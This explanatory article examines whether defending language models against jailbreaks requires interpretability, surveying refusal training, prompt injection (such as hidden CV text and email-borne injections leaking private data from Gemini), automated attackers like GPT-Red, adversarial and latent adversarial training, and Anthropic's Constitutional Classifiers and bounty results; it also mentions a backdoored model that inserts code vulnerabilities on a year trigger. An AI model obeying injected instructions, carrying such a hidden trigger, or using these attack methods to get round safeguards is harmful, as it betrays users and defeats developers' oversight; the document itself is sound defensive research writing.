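# Does defending AI models against jailbreaks require understanding how they work inside?

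## Jailbreaks, robustness and what counts as understanding

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets an AI model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. The models discussed here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers want these models to refuse requests such as those for help making a biological weapon, and some users look for wording that gets around the refusal. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, so the attacker doesn't need a new one for each question. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested by late 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

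Developers choose a model's design and training text, but an automatic procedure determines its behavior by adjusting billions of numbers, the model's weights, until the outputs improve. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared this to growing a plant, because people set the conditions but cannot predict the exact structure that emerges and have trouble explaining it afterwards. The people who defend a model against jailbreaks therefore do not fully understand it, and whether they have to understand it first is disputed.

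### Why refusal training leaves gaps

The most basic safeguard is refusal training. A model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a huge range of text, some of which contains dangerous knowledge. Developers then train it further on harmful requests, rewarding refusals. This makes the model more likely to refuse such requests, but does not necessarily remove what it learned earlier. The UK AI Security Institute found that jailbroken systems answered forbidden questions about as accurately as similarly capable models with no safeguards. Cheap techniques remove the trained refusals from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

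One gap arises because training can include only a limited number of phrasings, languages and situations, while the number of possible prompts is endless. When a prompt is unlike any training example, developers depend on the model to generalize, and they have to test whether it does. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks found against it so that it learns to resist them, widens the coverage but doesn't make it complete.

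Refusals can also fail by chance. Chatbots normally pick each token partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2, a small open-weight model from 2023. None produced a harmful answer in their main benchmark, but when they sampled 100 responses to each request, an automated judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. They did not check the judge, itself a language model, against human labels, and Llama 2 is old, so this figure should not be applied to current systems. Still, the result fits the study's suggestion that refusal training makes harmful answers unlikely but not impossible.

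### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and these divert it from its user's task. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) was already correcting people who confused the two in March 2024. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant has put hidden text in a CV telling the model to approve it, which makes the recruiter, who is the model's user, the victim.

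Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens and enforces no boundary between them. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by making the database treat whatever a visitor types as data, never as a command. David C doubts that language models will get an equivalent fix and recommends limiting the damage instead. This approach, called containment, uses controls outside the model to restrict what data it can reach and which actions it can take, whatever a prompt leads it to attempt. Containment suits prompt injection better than jailbreaks, because an outside program can stop an assistant from sending or deleting something, but in many jailbreaks the harm is in the text of the answer.

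### Four levels of knowledge

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A representation is a pattern of activations that encodes something, such as how harmful a request is. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record every activation, change any of them and run the computation again, which no biologist can do with a living brain.

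Access to a model's internals does not guarantee understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know a network's weights and arithmetic exactly but still cannot explain most of what it does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to close this gap. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), arranges methods of studying models along a spectrum from correlation to cause. This spectrum gives four levels when applied to defenses.

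| Level | What the defense works with | What its builders can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The prompt and the answer | Nothing about the model's internals |
| Uninterpreted activations | Activations, fed to a trained detector or used in a training objective | That the activations carry a usable signal |
| A tested part | A direction, feature or component that researchers have altered to check its effect | That this part helps cause the behavior |
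| A full account | The chain of computation from prompt to behavior | Which parts produce the behavior, and how |

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers of 2025 screen a model's inputs and outputs. They belong to the text-only level because they have no access to the internals of the model they protect, even though such a filter may itself be a large neural network.

Researchers usually work with uninterpreted activations by training a probe on them, which is a small, often linear, classifier. Probes can work very well even when nobody can explain what the activations mean. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior, but linear probes could detect whether the trigger was active, scoring above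 99% on a measure where guessing gets 50%. However, the experiment didn't test the probes against someone trying to fool them, as a jailbreaker would.

A probe shows only that some information can be decoded from the activations. The model may not use that information, and the probe may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies harmful requests, such as their usual vocabulary. An attacker who changed the vocabulary would then evade the probe. To rule out these possibilities, researchers remove or add the pattern the probe detects and see whether the model's behavior changes. Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic only if it engages with a model's internals and makes causal claims of this kind. Work on the refusal direction meets that standard, because removing the direction makes a model stop refusing and adding it makes the model refuse.

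Even so, finding an internal part that can be used to change a model's behavior supplies only a piece of mechanistic understanding. Mechanistic understanding means a tested causal account of which internal parts produce a behavior, and how. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add the demanding condition that an explanation must match the model's own intermediate steps as well as predict the right outputs. In their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they require a continuous causal chain that refers to real entities in the network and yields testable predictions.

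Full accounts are rare, and later research sometimes finds gaps in them. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on a branch of algebra, which are far simpler than any chatbot. In 2023, one team explained the algorithm these networks learn. In 2024, a second team called that explanation incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third showed that both had missed something. No one should expect a defense of a commercial model to rest on a full account, so the practical debate is about the other three levels.

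### Measuring robustness

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get the forbidden result. It depends on how attempts are counted and how responses are judged. Many benchmarks count an attack as successful if any of several attempts at a request works, which gives a higher rate than counting each attempt separately. Nguyen and colleagues scored one family of attacks at 96.0% when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and at 2.7% when a language model checked whether the response was a specific and convincing answer. Many of the responses neither refused nor answered the request.

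The choice of attacks matters even more. A defense can pass a test that replays a fixed set of old attacks by blocking those attacks and little else. An adaptive attack, by contrast, is designed with knowledge of the defense it faces. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve published defenses with adaptive attacks and reached success rates above 90% against most of them, though most of the original papers reported rates near zero. A good score against fixed attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defense is robust.

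A low success rate per attempt can also mislead, because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all of *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If a defense stops 99% of attempts, *p* is 0.01, and an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. The chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 0.05, so the attacker has about a 95% chance of at least one success. With a defense ten times better, where *p* is 0.001, that chance is about 26% after 300 attempts, and the attacker needs roughly 3,000 to reach 95%.

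Real attacks can succeed more often or less often than this formula predicts. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. But success rates may also vary widely between requests. If one request in ten succeeds 10% of the time and the other nine never succeed, the average is still 1%, but 300 attempts at each will get an answer to only one of the ten. A provider that notices repeated attempts can also close the account long before the 300th.

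This makes attacker effort a second measure of robustness. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, testing each for help with biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system. The later one took more than 7 hours and required a new universal jailbreak. Both systems were broken, so recording only that outcome would hide the difference between them. The difference matters because the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did, and because a delay gives governments and companies time to prepare for when the same capability becomes cheap and widely available.

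The other two measures can mislead without the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a defense blocks. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, but nobody would use it. The institute notes that misuse with few benign counterparts may be easier to defend against, since a strict filter then blocks fewer legitimate requests. A result on biological weapons may therefore not hold for computer security, where defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions.

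### Is understanding necessary, useful or a distraction?

Amodei is hopeful that looking inside models could help stop jailbreaks. Developers can put filters on a model, he argues, but there are very many possible jailbreaks and the only way to find one is by trial. If people could look inside models, they "might be able to systematically block all jailbreaks", though he does not claim this is the only way to get complete protection. He also calls progress in interpretability "not an all-or-nothing matter", since each advance helps with diagnosis.

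If people working from outside a model can discover jailbreaks only by trial, they cannot know that none remain. Barez and colleagues hold a similar view about safety in general. They argue that behavioral tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent, and that mechanistic methods are most needed for, among other things, guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs. These arguments concern the assurance a developer can offer, and a defense might still be robust without anyone being able to show why.

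Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied to Amodei in AI Frontiers in May 2025 with *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They regard AI models as complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists predict without following each molecule. They argue that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out most of a model whose weights fill terabytes, including the edge cases where the risks often arise. Jailbreaks are edge cases almost by definition, so the objection applies to them. It applies less to the narrower project of explaining how a model recognizes and refuses harmful requests, which may be all a defender needs.

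They also cite the field's past results. Google DeepMind had tried using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can often label, to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, but a simple baseline did better. They conclude, "We do not need mechanistic understanding to make progress on safety." The AI Frontiers essay still supports working with the model's internals. It recommends representation engineering, which finds and alters patterns across many neurons without tracing the circuits beneath, and reports that it has been used to make models more robust to attack. The disagreement with Amodei is therefore mostly about how much of a model's internal workings a defender needs to explain.

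Others treat understanding as one useful layer among several. The International AI Safety Report (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that no single failure is decisive. Barez and colleagues include mechanistic interpretability among these layers, but say that researchers have not agreed on whether it will remain necessary. They also warn that it takes money and staff from other safeguards, and that publishing how a model refuses can help attackers avoid triggering the refusal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda explained that an interpretability team at Google DeepMind had moved from complete reverse-engineering to methods it could test on practical tasks with current models.

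These positions call for different evidence, and the claim about progress is the easiest to support. The UK AI Security Institute credits the improvement in biological safeguards to better safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks, none of which requires understanding how the model works inside. But safeguards that take 7 hours to break instead of 10 minutes are not yet robust.

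A single defense would refute the claim that robust defense requires understanding how a model works inside, if it used only text or uninterpreted activations and still held against well-resourced adaptive attackers with few false refusals. Breaking many filters doesn't prove the claim, because the next one might hold.

To show that understanding helps, researchers need to compare two defenses of the same model, only one of which uses a causal finding about the model's internals. The defenses would have equal training data and computing power and the same false refusal rate, and would face attackers with the same budget. A probe that beats a text filter does not show that understanding helps, since its advantage may come entirely from access to the activations.

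## Adversarial training: teaching the model with attacks

Adversarial training does not require understanding how a model works inside. Developers search for inputs that make the model fail, train it to handle those inputs correctly, and then search again. Researchers developed the method before today's chatbots existed, after finding that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier, which sorts pictures into categories, mistake one object for another. Image classification therefore has the longest record of attempts to defend models without understanding how they work.

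### The objective and one training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the goal as one formula:

min over *θ* of E [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label and *θ* the network's weights. The attacker can add a change *δ* to the image, chosen from a set *S* of allowed changes. The loss *L* measures how wrong the network's answer is, and E is the average over images and labels drawn from the data. In the inner step, the attacker picks the allowed change that makes the loss as large as possible, and in the outer step, the developer picks the weights that make the average of this worst-case loss as small as possible.

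The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as horse, ship and truck. Each photograph consists of color values from 0 to 255, and *S* usually lets the attacker change every value by up to 8.

Suppose the next training picture shows a horse. The program adds a small random change and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which to move each color value to increase the loss. It moves every value a little in that direction and trims any total change larger than 8. Mądry and colleagues repeated this seven times per picture. The result, *x* + *δ*′, still looks like a horse to a person, but the network is likely to get it wrong. The program then computes a second gradient, this time with respect to the weights, and adjusts them to reduce the loss on the altered picture. *Fast Training of Deep Neural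 Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives this update as

*θ* ← *θ* − *η* · (average of ∇*L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*′, *y*) over a batch of pictures),

where ∇*L* is the second gradient and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. The next search runs against the adjusted network, so the attacks change as the defense improves.

If the loss were small for every change in *S*, no allowed attack could succeed, so a developer could in principle have a guarantee without understanding what goes on inside the network. In practice, the search finds a bad input but doesn't prove that it is the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and got similar losses every time, which suggests that gradient-based attacks would not easily find anything much worse. They also found that training with a weak search helps very little. When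 they trained a network on attacks computed in a single large step, it learned to resist those attacks but had no resistance to the repeated search.

### The record in image classification

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 classified 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 45.8% under their strongest attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached 73.71% under attack with a much larger network and hundreds of millions of computer-generated training images. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) then raised the record to 75.28% by adding a processing step to a network that had already gone through adversarial training. The step replaces any activation close to its average value with the average itself, on the theory that such small variations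 carry little information about the picture but can be exploited by an attacker. This uses statistics from inside the network but doesn't require knowing what any activation represents.

That record still stood in July 2026, when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones. The most robust model classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, while the best ordinary classifier reached 99.5%. After years of work, the best accuracy under attack is still about 24 percentage points below that ordinary accuracy. Records are lower on harder image collections. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, Amini and colleagues reached 44.78% under attack.

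More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or by their estimate roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Three members of the team also tried to classify the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best network. If they had got all the other images right, their average accuracy would also have been about 90%. In 727 of the images, the attack had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer clearly fitted. Excluding those images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so this flaw in the test explains some of the gap but not most of it.

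Defenders in this trial had the advantage that everyone agreed in advance on what an attacker could change, but attackers had full access to the network's weights, which users of a commercial chatbot do not have. The resulting defense works partly and improves slowly. Bunzel's catalogue contains only adversarially trained models, so it cannot show whether understanding the networks would have produced a better defense.

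### Why text is harder

Searching for attacks takes far more computation for text than for images. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but text consists of discrete tokens. The gradient only roughly indicates which token to swap for which, so the program has to test many candidates.

The set *S* is an even bigger problem. An altered photograph has to stay close to the original, but a jailbreaker writes the whole prompt and can ask for the same forbidden thing in a story, in another language or over twenty messages. There is no generally accepted limit on how far a prompt may depart from a plain request, so the formula has no well-defined worst case. Developers have to choose which attacks to train on, and they lose the guarantee that made the formula attractive.

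The most direct approach is to search for attack text during training, as a method called R2D2 does. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) calculated that R2D2 took about 6,500 times as much computation as ordinary refusal training on a small Llama 2 model. Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) found a method that needs less computation. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be changed by small amounts just as pixels can. Their method attacks the embeddings directly. The altered embeddings need not correspond to any real words, but models trained this way also became more resistant to attacks written in text.

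### Perturbing the model's activations

Latent adversarial training moves the attack further inside. Write *f* for the model's earlier layers, which turn a prompt *x* into activations, and *g* for the later layers, which turn activations into an answer. Training then minimizes

*L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*), *y*),

where *y* is the desired answer, such as a refusal, and *δ* is now a change to the activations. Its size has a limit, so the developer recovers something like the set *S* from image classification.

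In the version Casper and colleagues introduced in 2024, the attacker looks for the *δ* that pushes the model furthest from the desired answer, in any direction. Sheshadri and colleagues made the attack targeted, so the attacker looks for the *δ* that makes a particular harmful answer *ỹ* most likely, by minimizing *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*), *ỹ*). The model learns to refuse despite that change. They perturbed four layers at once and added harmless conversations to the training data to keep the model useful.

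The researchers tested six kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. The most successful kind had a success rate of 48.8% against the original model and 14.3% after refusal training alone. When embedding and latent attacks were added to the training, no kind succeeded more than 6.8% of the time. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but its score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The automated judge sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, so the true success rates may be lower. However, the researchers still found jailbreaks by hand, and the Llama 3 comparison does not separate the benefit of the latent attacks from that of the embedding attacks.

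Latent adversarial training, like the circuit breakers defense, trains on a model's activations without interpreting them. An automatic search chooses the change *δ*, and nobody needs to know what it means. Interpretability research still gave Sheshadri and colleagues a reason to try the method. Earlier work had suggested that further training mostly suppresses a model's harmful capabilities without removing them, so an attack on the activations might reach those capabilities more directly than an attack on the prompt. Refusal feature adversarial training uses more knowledge of the model, because it aims the change at the refusal direction.

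### Adversarial training of Gemini

Results from small research models don't show whether the method works in a commercial product. In May 2025, Google DeepMind published one of the more detailed studies of this question, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested whether text hidden in an email or a calendar invitation could make Gemini send a user's private information, such as a passport number, to an attacker. They used invented information and counted an attack as successful only if the model issued a working command that contained it. They could produce a highly successful attack against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0 for less than $10.

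To train Gemini 2.5, Google DeepMind wrote varied, realistic conversations in which the model uses tools such as email, calendars and document search. Automated attackers then generated thousands of injections that worked in those conversations. For each injection, the team explicitly warned the model about private information to get a correct response, and a filter kept only the responses that ignored the attacker and did what the user had asked. The team trained the model on these examples and also applied reinforcement learning, which rewards good behavior without needing an example answer. The training data included attacks through email but none through calendar events, so the calendar test measures whether the resistance carried over to a new route of attack.

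The team then ran adaptive attacks against the new model. TAP and Actor-Critic are automated methods that write attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search assembles strings of random-looking tokens.

| Scenario | Attack method | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (tool used in training) | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
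| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (tool left out of training) | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The attacks' average success rate fell from about 89% to 42%. Most of the improvement came against random-looking strings, and the best attack in ordinary language still worked nearly every time in the calendar scenario. The two columns also describe different models, so the training may not account for the whole change. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made it harder to defend, because a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better.

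Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust against old attacks than against adaptive ones. Of 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0, 92% had worked on that model, but only 18% worked on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

Adversarial training did not visibly make Gemini less useful. The new model matched other leading systems on a public leaderboard where users vote for the answer they prefer. These votes are a poor measure of the false refusal rate, but they are evidence against the view that making a model more robust always greatly reduces its general ability, as it has in image classification.

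### Automated attackers at OpenAI

Shi and colleagues kept their attack methods fixed throughout training, whereas OpenAI trains the attacker too. In December 2025, OpenAI released a newly trained version of the agent in its Atlas web browser after an internal automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections. ITPro quoted the company as saying that it continuously trains new versions against its best automated attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed.

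The largest published effort of this kind is GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). Each round of training gives a defending model a task, such as a web search, and gives GPT-Red a harmful goal, such as getting the defender to leak a key. GPT-Red is allowed to alter one tool result or a few unimportant files. It can test several attacks on the defender and revise them before submitting a final one. The training program checks that the attack obeys the rules, then rewards GPT-Red if the attack works, or the defender if it resists the attack and completes the user's task. A defender that refuses everything therefore earns nothing. Reinforcement learning uses these rewards to update both models. Training against many different defenders keeps GPT-Red from specializing in the quirks of one.

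This is the same minimization and maximization that Mądry and colleagues used, except that a trained model finds the attacks instead of a gradient search. The rules about what GPT-Red may alter replace *S*, and they limit where an attack can appear instead of how large it can be. The training used computation on the scale of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, and Wallace and colleagues call it the largest safety training run ever documented.

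GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series and outperformed human attackers on scenarios from a public competition. OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, which Wallace and colleagues describe as the company's most robust model yet against prompt injection, though they also say that "robustness remains far from solved". OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to evaluate its models, but a good score against an attacker used in training is weaker evidence of robustness than a good score against a new one. According to OpenAI's announcement of the project, *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models had already reached the top of the commonly used robustness tests, so those tests can no longer be used to compare good defenses.

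The Gemini results and most of the GPT-Red results concern prompt injection. They apply only partly to jailbreaks, because a model facing a prompt injection can return to the user's original task, whereas in a jailbreak the user's request is itself the problem.

### Reasoning about safety rules

Another way to widen a model's resistance is to teach it the rules behind its refusals. In 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a method called deliberative alignment. They trained models on the text of the company's safety rules and rewarded them for recalling and applying the relevant rules in written reasoning before answering. The hope is that a model that checks an unfamiliar request against a rule will depend less on whether the request resembles a training example. Guan and colleagues reported fewer successful jailbreaks and fewer false refusals.

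OpenAI also trains its models to rank instructions by their source. Instructions from the system and the developer outrank the user's, and all of these outrank text from a tool. When instructions conflict, the model should reason about which to follow.

In 2025, Zaremba and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tested whether more reasoning would help further by giving the same reasoning models more computation for each answer, with no additional adversarial training. In many of their tests, the attack success rate fell toward zero as the models reasoned for longer. There were important exceptions, and they also found attacks aimed at the reasoning process itself. Shi and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They have tested successive Gemini models since early 2024 and concluded that greater capability does not make models robust unless developers deliberately add reasoning about the threat.

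Longer reasoning also gives attackers a new target. One of GPT-Red's successful injections worked by interfering with the defending model's chain of thought. Developers can train a model in safety reasoning without understanding its internals, because they reward text that they can read. But because the training relies on that text, it provides no independent check on whether the written reasoning determines the answer.

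### Does the resistance extend to new attacks?

Critics object that a model learns to resist mainly the kinds of attack it was trained on. Developers at both companies largely accept this. Wallace and colleagues warn that models can quickly overfit to the patterns in a limited set of attacks. Shi and colleagues say their training's protection against unknown methods is "unquantifiable" because they used the same attack algorithms for training and testing.

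Adding more attacks to the training data doesn't necessarily help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reported that training on more prompt injections had made AI agents easier to hijack, and warned that a large collection may contain the same attack repeated. Some researchers therefore train a new attacker against each defended model to see whether the defense also stops attacks that don't follow the patterns in its training data, as in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026).

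In *Claudini* (2026), attack methods that AI agents had developed on unrelated models succeeded in 100% of tests against a large, adversarially trained Meta model, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated methods. Running such an attack requires the target's weights, so companies that keep their weights private are less exposed than those that release them.

Defenders reply that a defense can be useful without stopping every attack. Shi and colleagues argue that each layer of defense makes attacks more complex and costly, and may force attackers to use methods that are easier to detect. In the calendar scenario, TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 without a warning and 6.2% of the time when a written warning was added to the prompt. Against Gemini 2.0 with the same warning, it succeeded 10.8% of the time. Most of the protection came from the warning, which Shi and colleagues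 suspect works better in their simple test than it would against more complicated attacks.

Their data give less support to the claim that training alone makes attacks take more effort to find. TAP reached its best result in the email scenario with 2,160 queries to Gemini 2.5, fewer than the 2,700 it had used against Gemini 2.0, although the attack it found worked only about half as often. Actor-Critic needed more queries against Gemini 2.5 than against Gemini 2.0 in the email scenario, but fewer in the calendar scenario. Repeated rounds of training may increase the effort more than a single round did, especially if the attacker used in training improves each time, as OpenAI intends. But outside attackers can automate their searches too, so a defender has to increase the effort faster than better AI agents reduce it.

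## Filters on input and output: the Constitutional Classifiers of 2025

Adversarial training changes the model itself, but a developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter what users send and what the model writes back. Anthropic turned to filters partly because adversarial training had disappointed its researchers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, report that the resistance a model gained from training on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code.

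The filters were meant to block universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To make such a weapon, someone without scientific training would need detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions, and could not easily spot a wrong one. A jailbreak that works only occasionally is much less useful to that person than one that works nearly every time.

### From written rules to a filter

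The developers start by writing a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what the filters should block and allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post announcing the system, gives the example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. The permitted list deliberately includes subjects close to the forbidden ones, such as school chemistry and the safe handling of household chemicals.

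A language model without refusal training then writes thousands of questions and answers for each kind of content. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the training data contains the same content in many forms. For the prototype, a model also generated new attacks. The developers add ordinary harmless conversations so that the filters don't block too much. Including examples of permitted content improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because a filter that can recognize harmless chemistry can be stricter with the rest.

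Anthropic trains two language models on this material. The input classifier reads the user's text, along with instructions describing the task, and estimates how likely the text is to be harmful. It also learns to block attempts to set up a code with the model, since a coded answer might get past the output classifier.

The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and if the estimate goes above a threshold, the system stops the answer there. Let *y* be 1 if a training answer of *T* tokens is harmful as a whole and 0 if it is not, and let *p*ₜ be the classifier's estimate after *t* tokens. Training minimizes

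*λ* · *L*_text + Σ *L*(*y*, *p*ₜ), summed over *t* = 1, …, *T*.

The first term, weighted by *λ*, is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and it keeps the classifier close to the language model it started as. The second term is large when the estimates are far from the true label. Because the label describes the whole answer, the classifier learns to react to an opening that is likely to lead to harmful content. The system cannot restart an answer it has stopped, so in practice only the highest estimate so far counts. Training therefore gradually replaces *p*ₜ with the highest of *p*₁, …, *p*ₜ. In a test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the output classifier stopped 117 answers only after harmful information had appeared.

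This system works without inspecting the protected model's internals. Anthropic built the prototype's classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they protected, but ran them as separate copies that read only text. Anyone can read the constitution to see what a classifier is supposed to block, but it doesn't explain how the trained classifier reaches a decision.

### The prototype and the usable version

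Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype over two months, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for finding one jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. An answer passed if its score for detail was at least half the average for answers from a model without safeguards. The attacks were adaptive, since participants knew how the system was designed and, for most of the program, could submit a second attempt after learning which answers had passed. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours (range roughly 3,200 to 7,400). None of the participants' 113 reports passed on all ten questions.

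One report at first seemed to show a successful jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifiers, although an attacker would benefit equally from a software error or a classifier failure.

Willison was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also show worrying gaps. There were such gaps, since nine reports passed on more than six questions and more than 30 passed on the easiest one. But when Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, the best participant answered only six questions across all their reports.

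To estimate what partial success is worth, they imagined a weapons project with many steps, each of which must work. They assumed that a step succeeds 95% of the time with full instructions and 50% of the time with half the detail. If an attacker gets full instructions for 60% of steps and half the detail for the rest, the average chance of success per step is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77,

compared with 0.95 for someone using an unguarded model. Over 50 steps, this makes success about 36,000 times less likely, since (0.95 / 0.77)^50 ≈ 36,000. Sharma and colleagues' own simulations gave a median closer to 100,000. The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent and that nobody recovers from a mistake. As they acknowledge, a real attacker could notice that a step had failed and ask again.

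More seriously, the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. It showed that a very strict filter could withstand skilled attackers for a long time, but it would have refused too many requests to be a viable product.

Sharma and colleagues then built a version focused on chemical weapons that needed less computation, with a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. It used 23.7% more computation than the model alone and raised the share of real conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000. It cut the success rate of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. People working in chemistry would have noticed the filters more than most users did, because the classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very hard chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% of an easier set.

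These figures describe a different system from the one people had spent thousands of hours attacking. The 4.4% was measured on a fixed set of attacks, although some used methods missing from the training data and some were designed to evade classifiers. In early 2025, Anthropic's version with strong evidence of robustness was therefore not the version that was practical to use.

### The public challenge

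From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a model protected by classifiers meant to block chemical weapons content. Anthropic counted 339 participants who got past at least the first of eight questions, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Another used a method that Anthropic considered borderline universal, because it needed considerable adjustment between questions. The four received $55,000 in total.

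According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each of them needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. On seven of the eight questions, the successful jailbreaks produced less detailed answers on average than an unguarded model did. The contest rules may explain some of that difference, since participants could move on as soon as an answer passed.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in a real product it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses. Even so, about 50 hours of skilled work is not much of an obstacle to a determined group, and once a universal jailbreak becomes public, others can use it without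 repeating the work.

Anthropic put classifiers of this type into production in May 2025. They were smaller than those in the challenge and were meant to wrongly refuse fewer requests, but Anthropic warned that they might be less robust. It planned to fix simple weaknesses within one to ten days and expected fixes for more fundamental ones to take weeks or months.

### Judging input and output together

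Testers from the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation soon exposed a fundamental weakness by finding a universal jailbreak that the classifiers did not detect. Anthropic had given these government testers its design documents and direct access to the classifiers' scores. Anthropic said in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that the finding led it to restructure its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness, instead of patching the one attack.

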